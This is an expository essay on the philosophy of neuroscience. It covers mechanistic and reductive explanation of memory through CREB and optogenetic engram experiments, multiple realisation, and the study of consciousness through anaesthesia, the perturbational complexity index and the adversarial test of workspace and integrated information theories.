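The physiologists Matteo Carandini and David Heeger call normalisation a canonical computation because so many circuits perform it. It is also a clear case of multiple realisation, since the circuits don't all perform it in the same way. In the fruit fly's sense of smell, it depends largely on inhibition at the endings of the receptor neurons. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for the visual cortex but have not agreed on one. Chirimuuta argues that we can explain why normalisation is so common without settling this. Neurons can fire only so fast, while the light or scent reaching an animal varies enormously. Dividing each neuron's response by the activity of the group keeps responses within range and makes neighbouring cells less likely to repeat each other's signals. We can also use this explanation to work out what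 would happen if things were different. If scenes varied little in contrast, for instance, a visual system would gain less from dividing, and more detail about synapses would not improve that answer.

Mechanists can reply that the formula meets their requirement better than it seems to. D and the sum refer to the activity of real neurons, and the division represents a causal relation that experimenters can test by exciting the neighbours. The fly and the cat may need separate explanations of how the division happens. The benefit to the animal is harder to accommodate, because it is not part of the circuit and does not make any particular neuron respond less. Similarly, the crows in Tinbergen's study help to explain why gulls remove eggshells, but not which nerves move the beak.

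Povich's account leaves some room for benefits of this kind. He counts an explanation as mechanistic whether it cites a mechanism's parts or the surroundings and inputs on which the mechanism depends. He also counts any organised set of entities as a mechanism, even if it has no clear boundaries. With definitions this broad, mechanists could probably count both Ross's case and Chirimuuta's as mechanistic. But the same definitions would weaken their position against Chemero and Silberstein, who could then say that two fingers, each adjusting to the other, are also an organised set of entities.

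## Memory and its molecules

The discovery of ion channels improved the explanation of the nerve impulse by adding detail from a lower level. Some philosophers expect explanations of behaviour to improve in the same way, and think a finished explanation of why an animal remembers something will mention only cells and molecules. Such an explanation would be a reduction, which accounts for a higher-level phenomenon or theory in terms of a lower-level one. Memory is the usual test case because experimenters can alter one kind of molecule in a mouse's brain and then find out what the mouse still remembers.

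### From bridge laws to interventions

Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of reduction in 1961. On his view, we reduce one theory to another by deducing its laws from the laws of the other. The two theories usually have different vocabularies, so the deduction needs extra premises, known as bridge laws, that connect the terms of one to the terms of the other. The standard example is a gas. If N molecules are flying about in a container of volume V, mechanics gives the pressure p through

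pV = (2/3)NE,

where E is the average energy of a molecule's motion. Temperature does not appear. The bridge law E = (3/2)kT, in which T is the temperature and k a constant, brings it in, and substituting for E gives

pV = NkT,

which is the ordinary gas law. This is Hempel's model of explanation again, with a law as the conclusion instead of an event.

To reduce memory in this way, we would need a psychological law, for instance that people remember material longer if they space out their practice. We would also need a bridge law that specified, in terms of neurons, exactly when someone remembers something, and nobody has such a law.

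The philosopher John Bickle thinks neuroscience reduces mind to molecules without bridge laws. *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces this "reductionism-in-practice" to his 2003 work. Researchers intervene on a molecule or cell and track what happens to behaviour. Bickle holds that when they find a systematic relationship between the intervention and the behaviour, they have reduced the behaviour. In his account, psychology helps them decide where to look and what to measure, but is not part of the finished explanation.

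His favourite evidence concerns how memories become lasting. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported sending bursts of rapid pulses down a bundle of nerve fibres leading into the hippocampus of anaesthetised rabbits. People need the hippocampus, a part of the brain, to form new memories of events. In 15 of 18 rabbits, a single pulse afterwards produced a larger response than before, for between half an hour and ten hours. This is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Researchers later worked out many of the steps. Strong activity opens a type of receptor that lets calcium into the receiving cell, and the calcium activates enzymes that add more receptors to the synapse. If the change is to last, enzymes must also activate CREB, a protein that switches on genes so that the cell makes new proteins.

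In 1994, Roussoudan Bourtchuladze and colleagues tested whether memory depends on CREB, using mice that lacked its two main forms. They used fear conditioning, in which a mouse receives a shock to the feet in a particular box or just after a tone, and later freezes when it is back in the box or hears the tone again. The mutants remembered normally for 30 to 60 minutes but had very poor memory a day later. Removing a molecule had impaired long-term but not short-term memory, which is the kind of result Bickle has in mind.

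*Molecular reduction* (2010) disputes his reading, arguing that the molecular pathway he chose is neither necessary nor sufficient for a memory to become lasting. There is some evidence for both claims. Jeffrey Kogan and colleagues found in 1997 that the same kind of mutant mice formed normal long-term memories if their training was spaced out, although these mice still had a minor form of CREB. The evidence against sufficiency is that CREB has other functions elsewhere. Biologists first described it in 1987 as a protein that increases the activity of the gene for somatostatin, a hormone. An active CREB molecule contributes to a memory only in the right cell, with the right connections.

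### Why some cells join a memory and others don't

About 70 per cent of the neurons in the lateral amygdala, a region essential for learned fear, receive the signals that a mouse needs to connect a tone with a shock, but only about a quarter change when the mouse learns. Han, Kushner and colleagues (2007) asked whether CREB affects which neurons change. They injected a virus that made extra CREB in 10 to 20 per cent of the cells there. In mutant mice that lacked enough CREB, this was enough to restore the memory of the tone.

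To see which cells had taken part, they looked for RNA from a gene called Arc, which stays in a cell's nucleus for only a few minutes after the cell has been active. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2013), in *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace*, report that cells with added CREB were about three times as likely as their neighbours to contain this RNA in normal mice, and about ten times as likely in the mutants. Cells given a version of CREB that cannot be activated were about one-twelfth as likely as their neighbours to contain it. Extra CREB did not turn Arc on without training, so the RNA was a fair sign that the cells had taken part.

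The same laboratory then tested whether the memory depended on these cells, using mice in which a toxin would kill only the neurons that had received the virus. Killing the CREB-rich cells after training reduced freezing to the tone, and the memory had not returned 12 days later. Killing a similar number of cells without extra CREB did not reduce freezing. Mice that had lost their CREB-rich cells kept older memories and could learn to fear the tone again.

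CREB probably influences selection by making cells easier to excite. Another group found that neurons with extra CREB fired at a lower threshold, and other work links CREB to more of one sodium channel component and less of one potassium channel. *Writing the Engram*, a review of how cells join a memory, describes the process as a competition that the more excitable neurons tend to win. This is a good molecular explanation of why one cell joined the memory and its neighbour did not.

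It is less clear that the answer applies to ordinary learning. Park, Jacob and colleagues note that the earlier experiments had raised CREB artificially for several days before training, so they could not show exactly when CREB mattered. Kim and colleagues add that nobody had established whether amygdala cells naturally differ in CREB at any given moment. The level of CREB also does not explain why the mouse fears this tone and not another, since a researcher could raise CREB in the same cells before training with either tone.

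### Recall by light

The biologist Richard Semon coined the word engram for the lasting trace that learning leaves in the body and that later makes recall possible. Killing cells can show that recall depends on them, but not that their activity is enough to produce it. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) tested whether activity is enough by turning engram cells on.

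They worked in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only 2 to 4 per cent of the main cells are active in any one setting. Their mice carried a genetic switch that made recently active neurons produce channelrhodopsin, an ion channel that opens in blue light. A drug in the food kept the switch off. They stopped the drug, shocked the mice in one box to label the neurons active at the time, and then resumed the drug. Later they moved the mice to a different box, where they had never been shocked, and shone light on the labelled cells through an optical fibre.

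The 12 mice in the main group froze about 15 per cent of the time when the light was on, and much less when it was off. Light had no such effect on 12 mice that had gone through the procedure without a shock, even though a similar share of their cells carried the channel. It also had no such effect on five mice whose labelled cells had been active in a safe box before they were shocked somewhere else. The effect therefore depended on which cells the light activated.

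Freezing of 15 per cent is low compared with the roughly 60 per cent that researchers typically report for mice returned to the box where they were shocked. It was low partly because the mice spent two days off the drug, long enough to label cells active in the home cage. Cutting this to one day raised freezing to about 25 per cent, and labelling cells and delivering light on both sides of the brain raised it to about 35 per cent.

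Liu and colleagues cautioned that cells sufficient for recall may not be necessary for it, since several parts of the hippocampus could each set off the fear. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* lists a later experiment by Christine Denny and colleagues, in which silencing the labelled cells of the dentate gyrus weakened recall. Even so, the cells are sufficient only if the mouse's other brain regions are working. Liu and colleagues think these cells represent the box, and that the fear arises when the cells' signals reach the amygdala, where learning has connected the box with the shock.

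A year later the same laboratory tried to create a memory of something that had not happened. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, let mice explore a safe box, A, and labelled the cells that were active there. The next day they shocked the mice in box B while shining light on the labelled cells. When the mice returned to A they froze more than before, although nothing bad had happened to them there. They did not freeze more in a third box, C. Mice whose labelled cells carried only a fluorescent protein, and so could not respond to light, did not show this increased freezing in A.

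The mice may have falsely remembered a shock in A, or the cells may simply have become a trigger for fear, as a tone can. Ramirez and colleagues themselves describe the lit cells as a stand-in for the stimulus in ordinary conditioning. In a further test, mice avoided the chamber whose cells had been lit during the shocks, so the effect was not limited to freezing, but neither freezing nor avoidance shows whether a mouse pictures a past event. If the mice do have a memory of a shock in A, it is false because nobody shocked them there. The same pattern of cells could belong to a true memory in a mouse with a different past, so a description of the cells alone leaves out part of what we mean by calling the memory false.

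The method failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. Ramirez and colleagues noted that about 30 per cent of active cells there were active in both of two boxes, compared with about 1 per cent in the dentate gyrus, and suggested that CA1 might depend more on the timing of activity. Another possibility is that the light pulsed too fast for CA1 cells. Ramirez and colleagues used the same settings in both places, but *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* cites later findings that CA1 cells respond better to four pulses a second than to the 20 used in the dentate gyrus.

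Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, returned to CA1 with a method that labels a cell only if it is active while the experimenter is shining a light. Earlier techniques labelled every cell active over minutes or hours, but with this one the researchers could separate the moments of a single training session. They labelled cells in one group of mice before the first shock, in another during the shocks, in a third while the mice were freezing afterwards, and in a fourth when they were not freezing.

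The next day, in a neutral box, activating the "shock" or "freezing" cells made mice freeze, while activating the cells from the other two periods did not. In the original box, silencing the "shock" or "freezing" cells reduced fear, while silencing the other cells did not. The groups had similar proportions of labelled cells, so the number of cells doesn't account for the difference. Mice also freeze when something sweeps overhead, but activating the cells labelled during that kind of freezing did not make them freeze again, so the "freezing" cells don't just control the animal's muscles.

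A mouse needs the time before the shock to learn what the box is like, and silencing CA1 during that time damaged the memory. Yet turning on the cells active then had no effect the next day. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the shock may change which cells represent the box. A cell's activity can therefore be needed for learning even if turning that cell on later does not bring the memory back. To say which cells mattered, they had to refer to what was happening to the mouse, and what it was doing, when each cell was active.

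### What stores the memory

None of these experiments shows which property of the labelled cells stores the memory. In 2015 Tomás Ryan and colleagues cast doubt on the traditional answer, which is the strength of the cells' synapses. Just after fear conditioning, they gave mice a drug that blocks protein synthesis. The next day the mice froze little in the box, and their labelled cells lacked the strengthened synapses seen in untreated mice. But the mice froze when the researchers activated those cells with light.

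This is awkward for Bickle's method. The drug had probably left the memory in place and made it harder to retrieve, but someone who blocked the proteins and tracked the behaviour would have concluded that the drug had destroyed the memory. The intervention was molecular and its effect on behaviour was clear, but interpreting that effect requires the psychological distinction between storing a memory and retrieving it.

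Work published in 2025 and 2026 has complicated the synaptic account without overturning it. In 2025, Marco Uytiepo and colleagues used electron microscopes to reconstruct connections between neurons that had been active during learning. Contrary to the slogan "cells that fire together wire together", these neurons showed no strong preference for connecting to each other. Instead they had more endings that each contacted several cells. *How memories may survive hibernation* (Mackenzie, August 2026) reported that mice in artificial hibernation rapidly lost and regrew half the connections in their memory centres, while key hubs survived. Live Science covered the same experiment in *Memory may not work how we thought*. If a memory lasts through that much loss, it can't need every synapse it began with. But the surviving hubs might be enough to hold it, so the finding does not rule out storage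 in synapses.

Other researchers look for memory inside the neuron, or outside neurons. In one experiment on sea slugs, RNA from trained animals made untrained ones react as if they had been trained. The Transmitter's *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’* (2026) covers the case for astrocytes, star-shaped cells that surround and support neurons. In *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026) find no direct causal evidence that such cells are a main store of memory, and note that RNA has transferred only simple memories.

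Mace and colleagues separate two claims that Bickle treats as one. They accept that researchers should intervene on cells and molecules, but think it premature at best to claim that an explanation needs to mention nothing else. They point out that experimenters knew to look in the hippocampus only because psychologists and others had already studied what it does. Bickle could answer that an explanation need not include the research that led to it. That answer works for the choice of brain region, but not for Ryan's mice, where the distinction between storage and retrieval is part of the result.

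One proposal is to stop looking for the engram as a particular physical thing and define it as any recurring causal pattern that links learning to the later repetition of a behaviour. Its proponents say that otherwise a folded napkin would count as having a memory of being folded. But it isn't obvious that their definition excludes the napkin, since a crease makes it fold the same way again.

### Multiple realisation

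If different structures can store a memory, an old objection to reduction becomes relevant again. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued that a mental state cannot be identical to one kind of brain state, because animals with very different brains could share it, a possibility known as multiple realisation. An octopus can presumably be hungry or in pain, though its nervous system is very unlike ours.

Jerry Fodor turned the point against bridge laws in 1974. Suppose that M is a mental state, and that P₁ in mice, P₂ in octopuses and P₃ in some future machine all produce it. The bridge law would then have to be

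M if and only if P₁ or P₂ or P₃ or ...

Fodor objected that the right-hand side is a list of unlike things, and that no law of physics or biology applies to the list as a whole. He compared this to money. Economists can state laws about payment, but coins, cheques and strings of shells have nothing physical in common that would explain those laws. He concluded that psychology is autonomous, meaning that it can have its own laws whatever its subjects are made of. Many philosophers of the time went further and treated the details of the brain as irrelevant to a theory of mind.

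William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that neuroscientists don't find brains as varied as this. Researchers identify brain areas partly by what they do, and compare them across species, which would hardly work if each species did the same job in an unrelated way. They also suspected that the comparison was unfair. We call both a human and an octopus "hungry" by ignoring large differences in how they behave, but then describe their brains in enough detail to make them look different. The brains might match just as well if we described them as coarsely as we describe hunger.

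Bickle has a molecular version of this reply. CREB is involved in lasting memory in sea slugs, flies and mice, so evolution seems to have kept the mechanism while brains changed. In 2024, Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues published an experiment that gives him some unexpected support. They exposed human cells in a dish, including cells derived from kidney, to chemical pulses that imitate the signals of learning. Four short, spaced pulses switched on a gene more strongly and for longer than one long pulse did, and also activated CREB more. This resembles the advantage of spaced practice, and may be the closest thing yet to a molecular explanation of a psychological law.

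But the kidney cells do not remember anything the way a mouse remembers a box. A shared molecule explains a shared feature, here the effect of spacing over minutes, but people also benefit from gaps of days or weeks. What the slug, the fly and the mouse each remember depends on how their neurons are connected. Circuits can vary even within a species. Mace and colleagues mention a group of about 30 neurons that controls movements of the crustacean gut, in which different underlying arrangements can produce the same output. The evidence therefore supports Bickle's view for some molecules and Fodor's for some circuits, but it can't settle the matter for memory in general.

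### Functional analysis and levels

Psychologists often explain an ability without mentioning the brain. One way to do this is functional analysis, which Robert Cummins described in 1975. It breaks an ability down into simpler abilities and shows how exercising them in the right order adds up to the original one. An assembly line makes a car because each worker can do one small task and the line arranges the tasks. Similarly, remembering consists of taking information in, storing it and retrieving it. The analysis does not specify what performs each step, so it could apply to a mouse, an octopus or a filing clerk.

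Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that a functional analysis, such as one that divides memory into storage and retrieval, is a mechanism sketch, which neuroscience completes by finding what stores and retrieves memories. Daniel Weiskopf objects that a psychological model can explain well even if its components do not match separate parts of the brain, because one part may do several jobs and one job may involve many parts. The objection has some force for memory, where storage may be spread over many regions, but it does not show that the brain is irrelevant. Ryan's result, which came from labelling cells, made it more plausible that storage and retrieval are separate.

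Instead of reduction, Craver proposes explanations that cover several levels at once. When a mouse learns to find a hidden platform in a pool of water, its hippocampus forms a map of the pool, synapses in the hippocampus change strength, and receptors at those synapses let in calcium. Each process is part of the one before it. For Craver, a level is only a position in this nesting of parts within wholes, and no level is privileged. A change in the receptors affects the mouse's swimming because of how the synapses and the hippocampus are organised. Researchers in different fields can each add facts that constrain the whole explanation.

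Craver uses mutual manipulability to tell a part of a mechanism from something that merely happens nearby. A component's activity belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if the component is part of the system and intervening on either the activity or the behaviour changes the other. The engram experiments found effects in both directions. Killing CREB-rich cells abolished a fear, and activating labelled cells with light produced one. Training a mouse or returning it to the box activates some of the same cells, as Arc and similar markers show. Bickle's "intervene molecularly and track behaviourally" tests only whether changing the component's activity changes the behaviour.

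Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter pointed out in 2016 that the second half is hard to carry out as stated. An intervention should change one factor alone, but nobody can make a mouse recall something without changing the cells whose activity makes up the recall. The change to the whole and the change to the part are the same event described at two levels, so neither causes the other. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich later accepted much of this, and now read such experiments as showing that a component lies on a causal path between an input, such as the box, and an output, such as freezing.

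Taken literally, either version may include too much. Fear speeds up a mouse's heart, and stopping the heart would prevent the mouse from recalling anything, but researchers don't study the heart as a memory store. Losing the amygdala cells has a much more specific effect. Stopping the heart ends all behaviour, whereas the mice that lost their CREB-rich cells lost one fear, kept older memories and could learn the lost fear again.

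## Consciousness under anaesthesia and after brain injury

Behaviour is a much poorer guide to consciousness than to memory. Memory researchers could tell whether a mouse remembered a box by timing how long it froze there, but a person who lies still and does not answer may be experiencing nothing, dreaming, or awake and unable to move. Some philosophers think that even a complete account of the brain would not explain why anyone experiences anything.

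### The hard problem and the real problem

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers gave this difficulty its usual name, the "hard problem". He separated it from several "easy" problems, such as how the brain integrates information, directs attention, reports on its own states and switches between waking and sleep. The easy problems may take a century or more to solve, but each is about something a person or brain does, and finding the mechanism responsible would solve it. The hard problem is why any of this processing comes with experience. Chalmers accepts that experience arises from a physical basis. But we could apparently understand every step by which a driver detects a red light and brakes, and still wonder why seeing red feels like anything.

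The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks researchers should start with what he calls the real problem, which is how processes in the brain and body can "explain, predict and control properties of consciousness". He posed it in a 2021 talk covered by Technology Networks' *Beast Machines and Hallucination Networks*. SelfAwarePatterns' *Anil Seth’s theory of consciousness* (2021) summarises his position as follows. The hard problem is why experience exists at all, while the real problem is why a particular experience is the way it is. The real problem also differs from the easy problems, because it concerns how an experience feels as well as what the person can do.

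Most people see a cup as a solid object in a particular place, but don't experience their own spleen that way. In 80,000 Hours' *Anil Seth on the predictive brain and how to study consciousness*, Seth suggests that this is because the brain's predictions about the inside of the body help to keep the body alive, and for that purpose it matters how well the organs are working, not where they are.

### Switching consciousness off

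Control is the furthest advanced of the three aims. William Morton demonstrated ether anaesthesia in Boston in 1846. More than 300 million patients a year now receive a general anaesthetic, according to *Windows to Consciousness*, a 2025 review.

For a long time the best clue to how the drugs work involved olive oil. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it an animal needs. If C is the pressure of an anaesthetic gas that a patient must breathe and λ is its solubility in oil, then roughly

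C × λ = constant.

For nitrous oxide, the anaesthetic pressure C is about 1.04 atmospheres and the oil/gas partition coefficient λ is about 1.4, so their product is about 1.5. For halothane, C is about 0.0075 atmospheres and λ is about 224, so the product is about 1.7. The pressures differ by a factor of nearly 140, but the products differ by only about 15 per cent. Meyer and Overton inferred that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells.

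*Touch, light, wounding*, a review of what anaesthetics do to plants, recounts how Nicholas Franks and William Lieb undermined this inference in 1984 by finding the same correlation in luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, with no fat present. The formula also predicts less than it seems to, because C is the pressure at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts them, and anaesthetics prevent that movement largely by acting on the spinal cord.

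Researchers have since concentrated on ion channels. Propofol and sevoflurane strengthen the effect of GABA-A receptors, which let chloride into a neuron and make it less likely to fire. Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, which admit calcium. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction* describes ketamine's effect on the cortex as almost the opposite of the other two drugs', because ketamine quietens inhibitory cells and leaves the cells they normally restrain overexcited.

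Even a single drug has several targets. *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?*, a 2026 study, compares the concentrations at which propofol has half its maximum effect on different channels. The concentration is 5.4 micromolar for the most common GABA-A receptor in the human brain, 4.2 for a channel called HCN1, and 3.1 for one type of receptor for the chemical messenger acetylcholine. A lower concentration means higher potency, so propofol would be classed as a drug against acetylcholine if potency were the only criterion.

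Altering a drug's possible target gives better evidence than measuring the drug's potency, which does not show which target matters for anaesthesia. In 2003 Rachel Jurd and colleagues changed one amino acid in the GABA-A receptors of mice. Propofol no longer stopped these mice from pulling away from a painful stimulus, and after a dose they got back on their feet much sooner than normal mice. The inhaled anaesthetics halothane and enflurane worked almost as well as in normal mice. Propofol therefore depends heavily on this receptor, while the inhaled drugs must have other important targets.

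A minority of researchers still look for one target that the inhaled drugs share. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* treats the olive-oil correlation as evidence for a shared target and proposes microtubules, protein tubes inside cells. But luciferase, a protein that has nothing to do with human consciousness, fits the same correlation, so the correlation can't single out one protein as the target.

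Others suspect that drugs with different molecular targets disrupt the same circuits, perhaps by weakening communication between the frontal and parietal cortex. This would be a case of multiple realisation, in which different molecular mechanisms produce the same state. Nobody has yet shown which change in the circuits removes experience.

Anaesthetists also may not always switch off consciousness. In a 2017 study, Robert Sanders and colleagues used a cuff to keep muscle relaxant out of one forearm of patients under general anaesthesia. Shortly after doctors inserted a breathing tube, 12 of 260 patients squeezed a hand when asked. People who have been unresponsive on ketamine often describe vivid dreams afterwards. Anaesthetists can observe that a patient doesn't respond and later remembers nothing, but either can happen without a complete loss of experience.

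### The perturbational complexity index

Doctors therefore need a way to tell whether someone is conscious without relying on a response. Casali and colleagues presented one, the perturbational complexity index (PCI), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (2013). They started from the idea that a conscious brain is both integrated, so that its parts affect one another, and differentiated, so that the parts do different things. The PCI measures both at once.

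A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse, which makes neurons in the cortex beneath it fire. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the voltage for the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers average the responses to about 150 pulses, which removes most activity that the pulse did not cause. From the averaged voltages they estimate the current at thousands of points on the cortex. They then fill a grid with a row for each point and a column for each moment, writing 1 where the pulse has produced a statistically significant current and 0 everywhere else.

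The next step is to find out how far a computer can compress the grid, using a method devised by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv. The method reads through the digits, copies from earlier ones for as long as it can, and ends a piece at the first digit that breaks the copy. Here are two strings of sixteen digits, cut into pieces in this way:

0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101

1 · 111110 · 000000000

Both strings contain six 1s, but the irregular one needs six pieces and the orderly one only three.

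Finally, the researchers correct for the size of the grid and the share of 1s in it. If c is the number of pieces, L the number of entries and p the share of 1s, then

PCI = c log₂L / (L × H), where H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A random grid with the same share of 1s would need roughly L × H / log₂L pieces. PCI is the number of pieces the real grid needs divided by that number. It is close to 0 for a very orderly response and close to 1 for a random one.

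A response can be simple because it stays local or because it is uniform, and one participant showed both kinds in deep sleep. Awake, the participant had a PCI of 0.51, because the pulse set off activity in many areas at different times. In deep sleep, a pulse of the same strength produced a brief response near the coil. A stronger pulse activated much of the cortex, but so uniformly that the grid was easy to compress. The PCI values for the two sleep responses were 0.21 and 0.23. Measuring only how far the activity spread would have made the sleeper look more conscious when the pulse was stronger.

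The results for healthy volunteers and 20 patients with brain injuries were as follows.

| State | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep (non-dreaming) sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state (awake but showing no sign of awareness) | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state (some signs of awareness) | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
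| Recovered from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost completely paralysed) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

Lighter sedation with propofol gave index values between 0.34 and 0.42. One volunteer scored 0.46 during REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. In this person the index tracked experience, not responsiveness. In 2015 Simone Sarasso and colleagues found the same with ketamine. Unresponsive volunteers had high values and later reported dreams.

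No unconscious person scored above 0.31 and no minimally conscious patient scored below 0.32, a very narrow gap for a study with so few patients. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, tested the index in more people. They first used 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious, and found a cutoff that classified every case correctly. Because they chose the cutoff using these same people, the perfect score shows that the conscious and unconscious cases were clearly separate, but not how well the cutoff would work on anyone new. The better test was in 38 minimally conscious patients, where the index detected consciousness in 36 (94.7 per cent).

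Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues in Moscow then applied the existing cutoff to their own patients. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020) reports high values in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients. The index may also be accurate when an ordinary recording of brain waves is misleading. *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, by Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues, reports high values in every minimally conscious patient studied, although the resting brain waves of some suggested otherwise.

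*Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a 2026 review, warns that the brain also responds to the coil's loud click and to any sensation it causes on the scalp. Attempts to remove those responses from the recording can distort the rest. A pulse aimed at damaged cortex may produce no usable response.

Of 43 patients whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative, nine had index values as high as those of conscious people. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these patients may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour does not reveal. This is the most important result and the hardest to check. Either the index identified patients whom every bedside test missed, or it gives false positives in about a fifth of vegetative patients. The 94.7 per cent figure cannot show which is true, because it measures how often the index detects consciousness that is present, not how often it gives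 false positives.

The low values have at least a partial explanation. Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, found that in vegetative patients the cortex briefly fell silent after the pulse, much as it does in deep sleep. The silence interrupted the chain of effects, so a complex response could not build up. This never happened in healthy people who were awake. The finding suggests a target for treatment, since some of these patients may have working tissue that could be kept from falling silent. It explains why the response is simple, but not why a simple response should go with a lack of experience.

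### A test of two theories

Theories of consciousness are meant to fill that gap. According to the global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and others, we become conscious of information when networks that include the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suddenly amplify it and broadcast it widely. Dehaene calls this burst "ignition". In his integrated information theory, Giulio Tononi starts from the features of experience, such as its unity and rich detail, and asks what a physical system must be like to have them. He concludes that the system must affect itself as a whole, in ways that its separate parts could not. He labels the amount of this integration Φ and expects it to be highest towards the back of the cortex.

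Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested two theories against each other in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed beforehand which results would count against each theory. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. They recorded brain activity in 256 people: 120 in scanners that track blood oxygen, 102 with sensors for the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

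Participants viewed faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes while looking out for two targets. Each image lasted 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced forwards, left or right. Everyone could see the images clearly but had to respond to very few of them, so the researchers could study brain activity largely unrelated to responding.

The researchers first asked where the brain held information about the image. Using electrode recordings, a computer program could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy at the back of the brain and about 70 per cent in the prefrontal cortex. But it could not tell which way a face was pointing from the prefrontal electrodes, and there was at most a faint trace of this information in the magnetic recordings. This counts against the workspace theory, because participants saw the direction and, according to the theory, the workspace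 should have broadcast it.

The theories also differed over how long brain activity should last. Tononi's side expected activity at the back of the brain to continue for as long as the image was visible. It did at 25 of 657 electrodes, enough to pass the agreed test, although information about the direction of a face faded after half a second. Dehaene's side expected one burst in the prefrontal cortex when the image appeared and another when it vanished, because the blank screen was a new experience. Many prefrontal electrodes registered the first burst, but none of the 655 registered both. The recordings were sensitive enough to detect such pairs in visual areas, so this was the workspace theory's clearest failure.

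Integrated information theory's clearest failure was its prediction that areas specialised for faces or objects would stay synchronised with early visual areas, in fast rhythms known as the gamma band, for as long as the image lasted. The synchrony that Ferrante and colleagues found was brief, slow and mostly a direct reaction to the image appearing. The workspace theory's prediction of brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex also failed on the measure agreed in advance, though a different measure, tried later, supported it.

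Tononi's supporters pointed out that only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. That could reasonably explain the missing synchrony, but it isn't evidence that the synchrony was there. Dehaene's supporters stressed that the first burst had come when they expected it, and added that the experiment could not test their central claim, about the difference between seeing something and failing to see it, because the images were always visible. This is an important limitation for both theories, since the experiment only compared experiences with each other, such as seeing a face and seeing an object, and had no condition in which people failed to see the image.

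In September 2023, after the researchers had announced their results at a conference but before they published them, 124 academics signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The New York Times (2025) describes two of their objections, that the theory might imply that even plants are slightly conscious and that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) set out the case at greater length in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied that the attack exposed a crisis in the rival view that consciousness is a kind of computation.

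The critics are right that the core of integrated information theory went untested. Nobody has calculated Φ for a real brain, and Ferrante and colleagues say they could test only where and when each theory expects activity. The theory's proponents could give up its predictions about brain areas and keep the rest. But the same is true of the workspace theory, which the letter did not call pseudoscience. The charge is also odd because the proponents had agreed in advance what would count against their theory, and it then publicly failed one of the tests.

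Joel Snyder, one of the critics, made the stronger point that other theories could have produced the same predictions. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, makes a similar argument and locates the main problem in the measurements rather than the theories. For instance, a failed prediction about the prefrontal cortex counts equally against some other theories that give this region a central role. Recordings from single neurons might distinguish between the theories better, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

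The results also settled a bet the neuroscientist Christof Koch made with Chalmers in 1998 that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023, and Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* links his concession to the outcome of this experiment.

### Whether the hard problem would dissolve

Seth expects progress on the real problem to dissolve the hard problem rather than solve it. In The Montreal Review's *Anil Seth on the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, he compares this to the study of life. Many people once thought that physics and chemistry could never explain living things, and that these must also have some vital force. Biologists explained metabolism, growth and heredity separately, rather than how matter comes to have this force, until there seemed to be nothing left for the force to explain.

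Chalmers had already answered this comparison with vitalism in 1995. People who believed in a vital force doubted that a physical system could do what living things do, such as reproduce, and biologists removed the doubt by showing how it could. The hard problem doesn't depend on a doubt of that kind, because someone could accept a full explanation of how we see, remember and speak and still want to know why experience accompanies these abilities.

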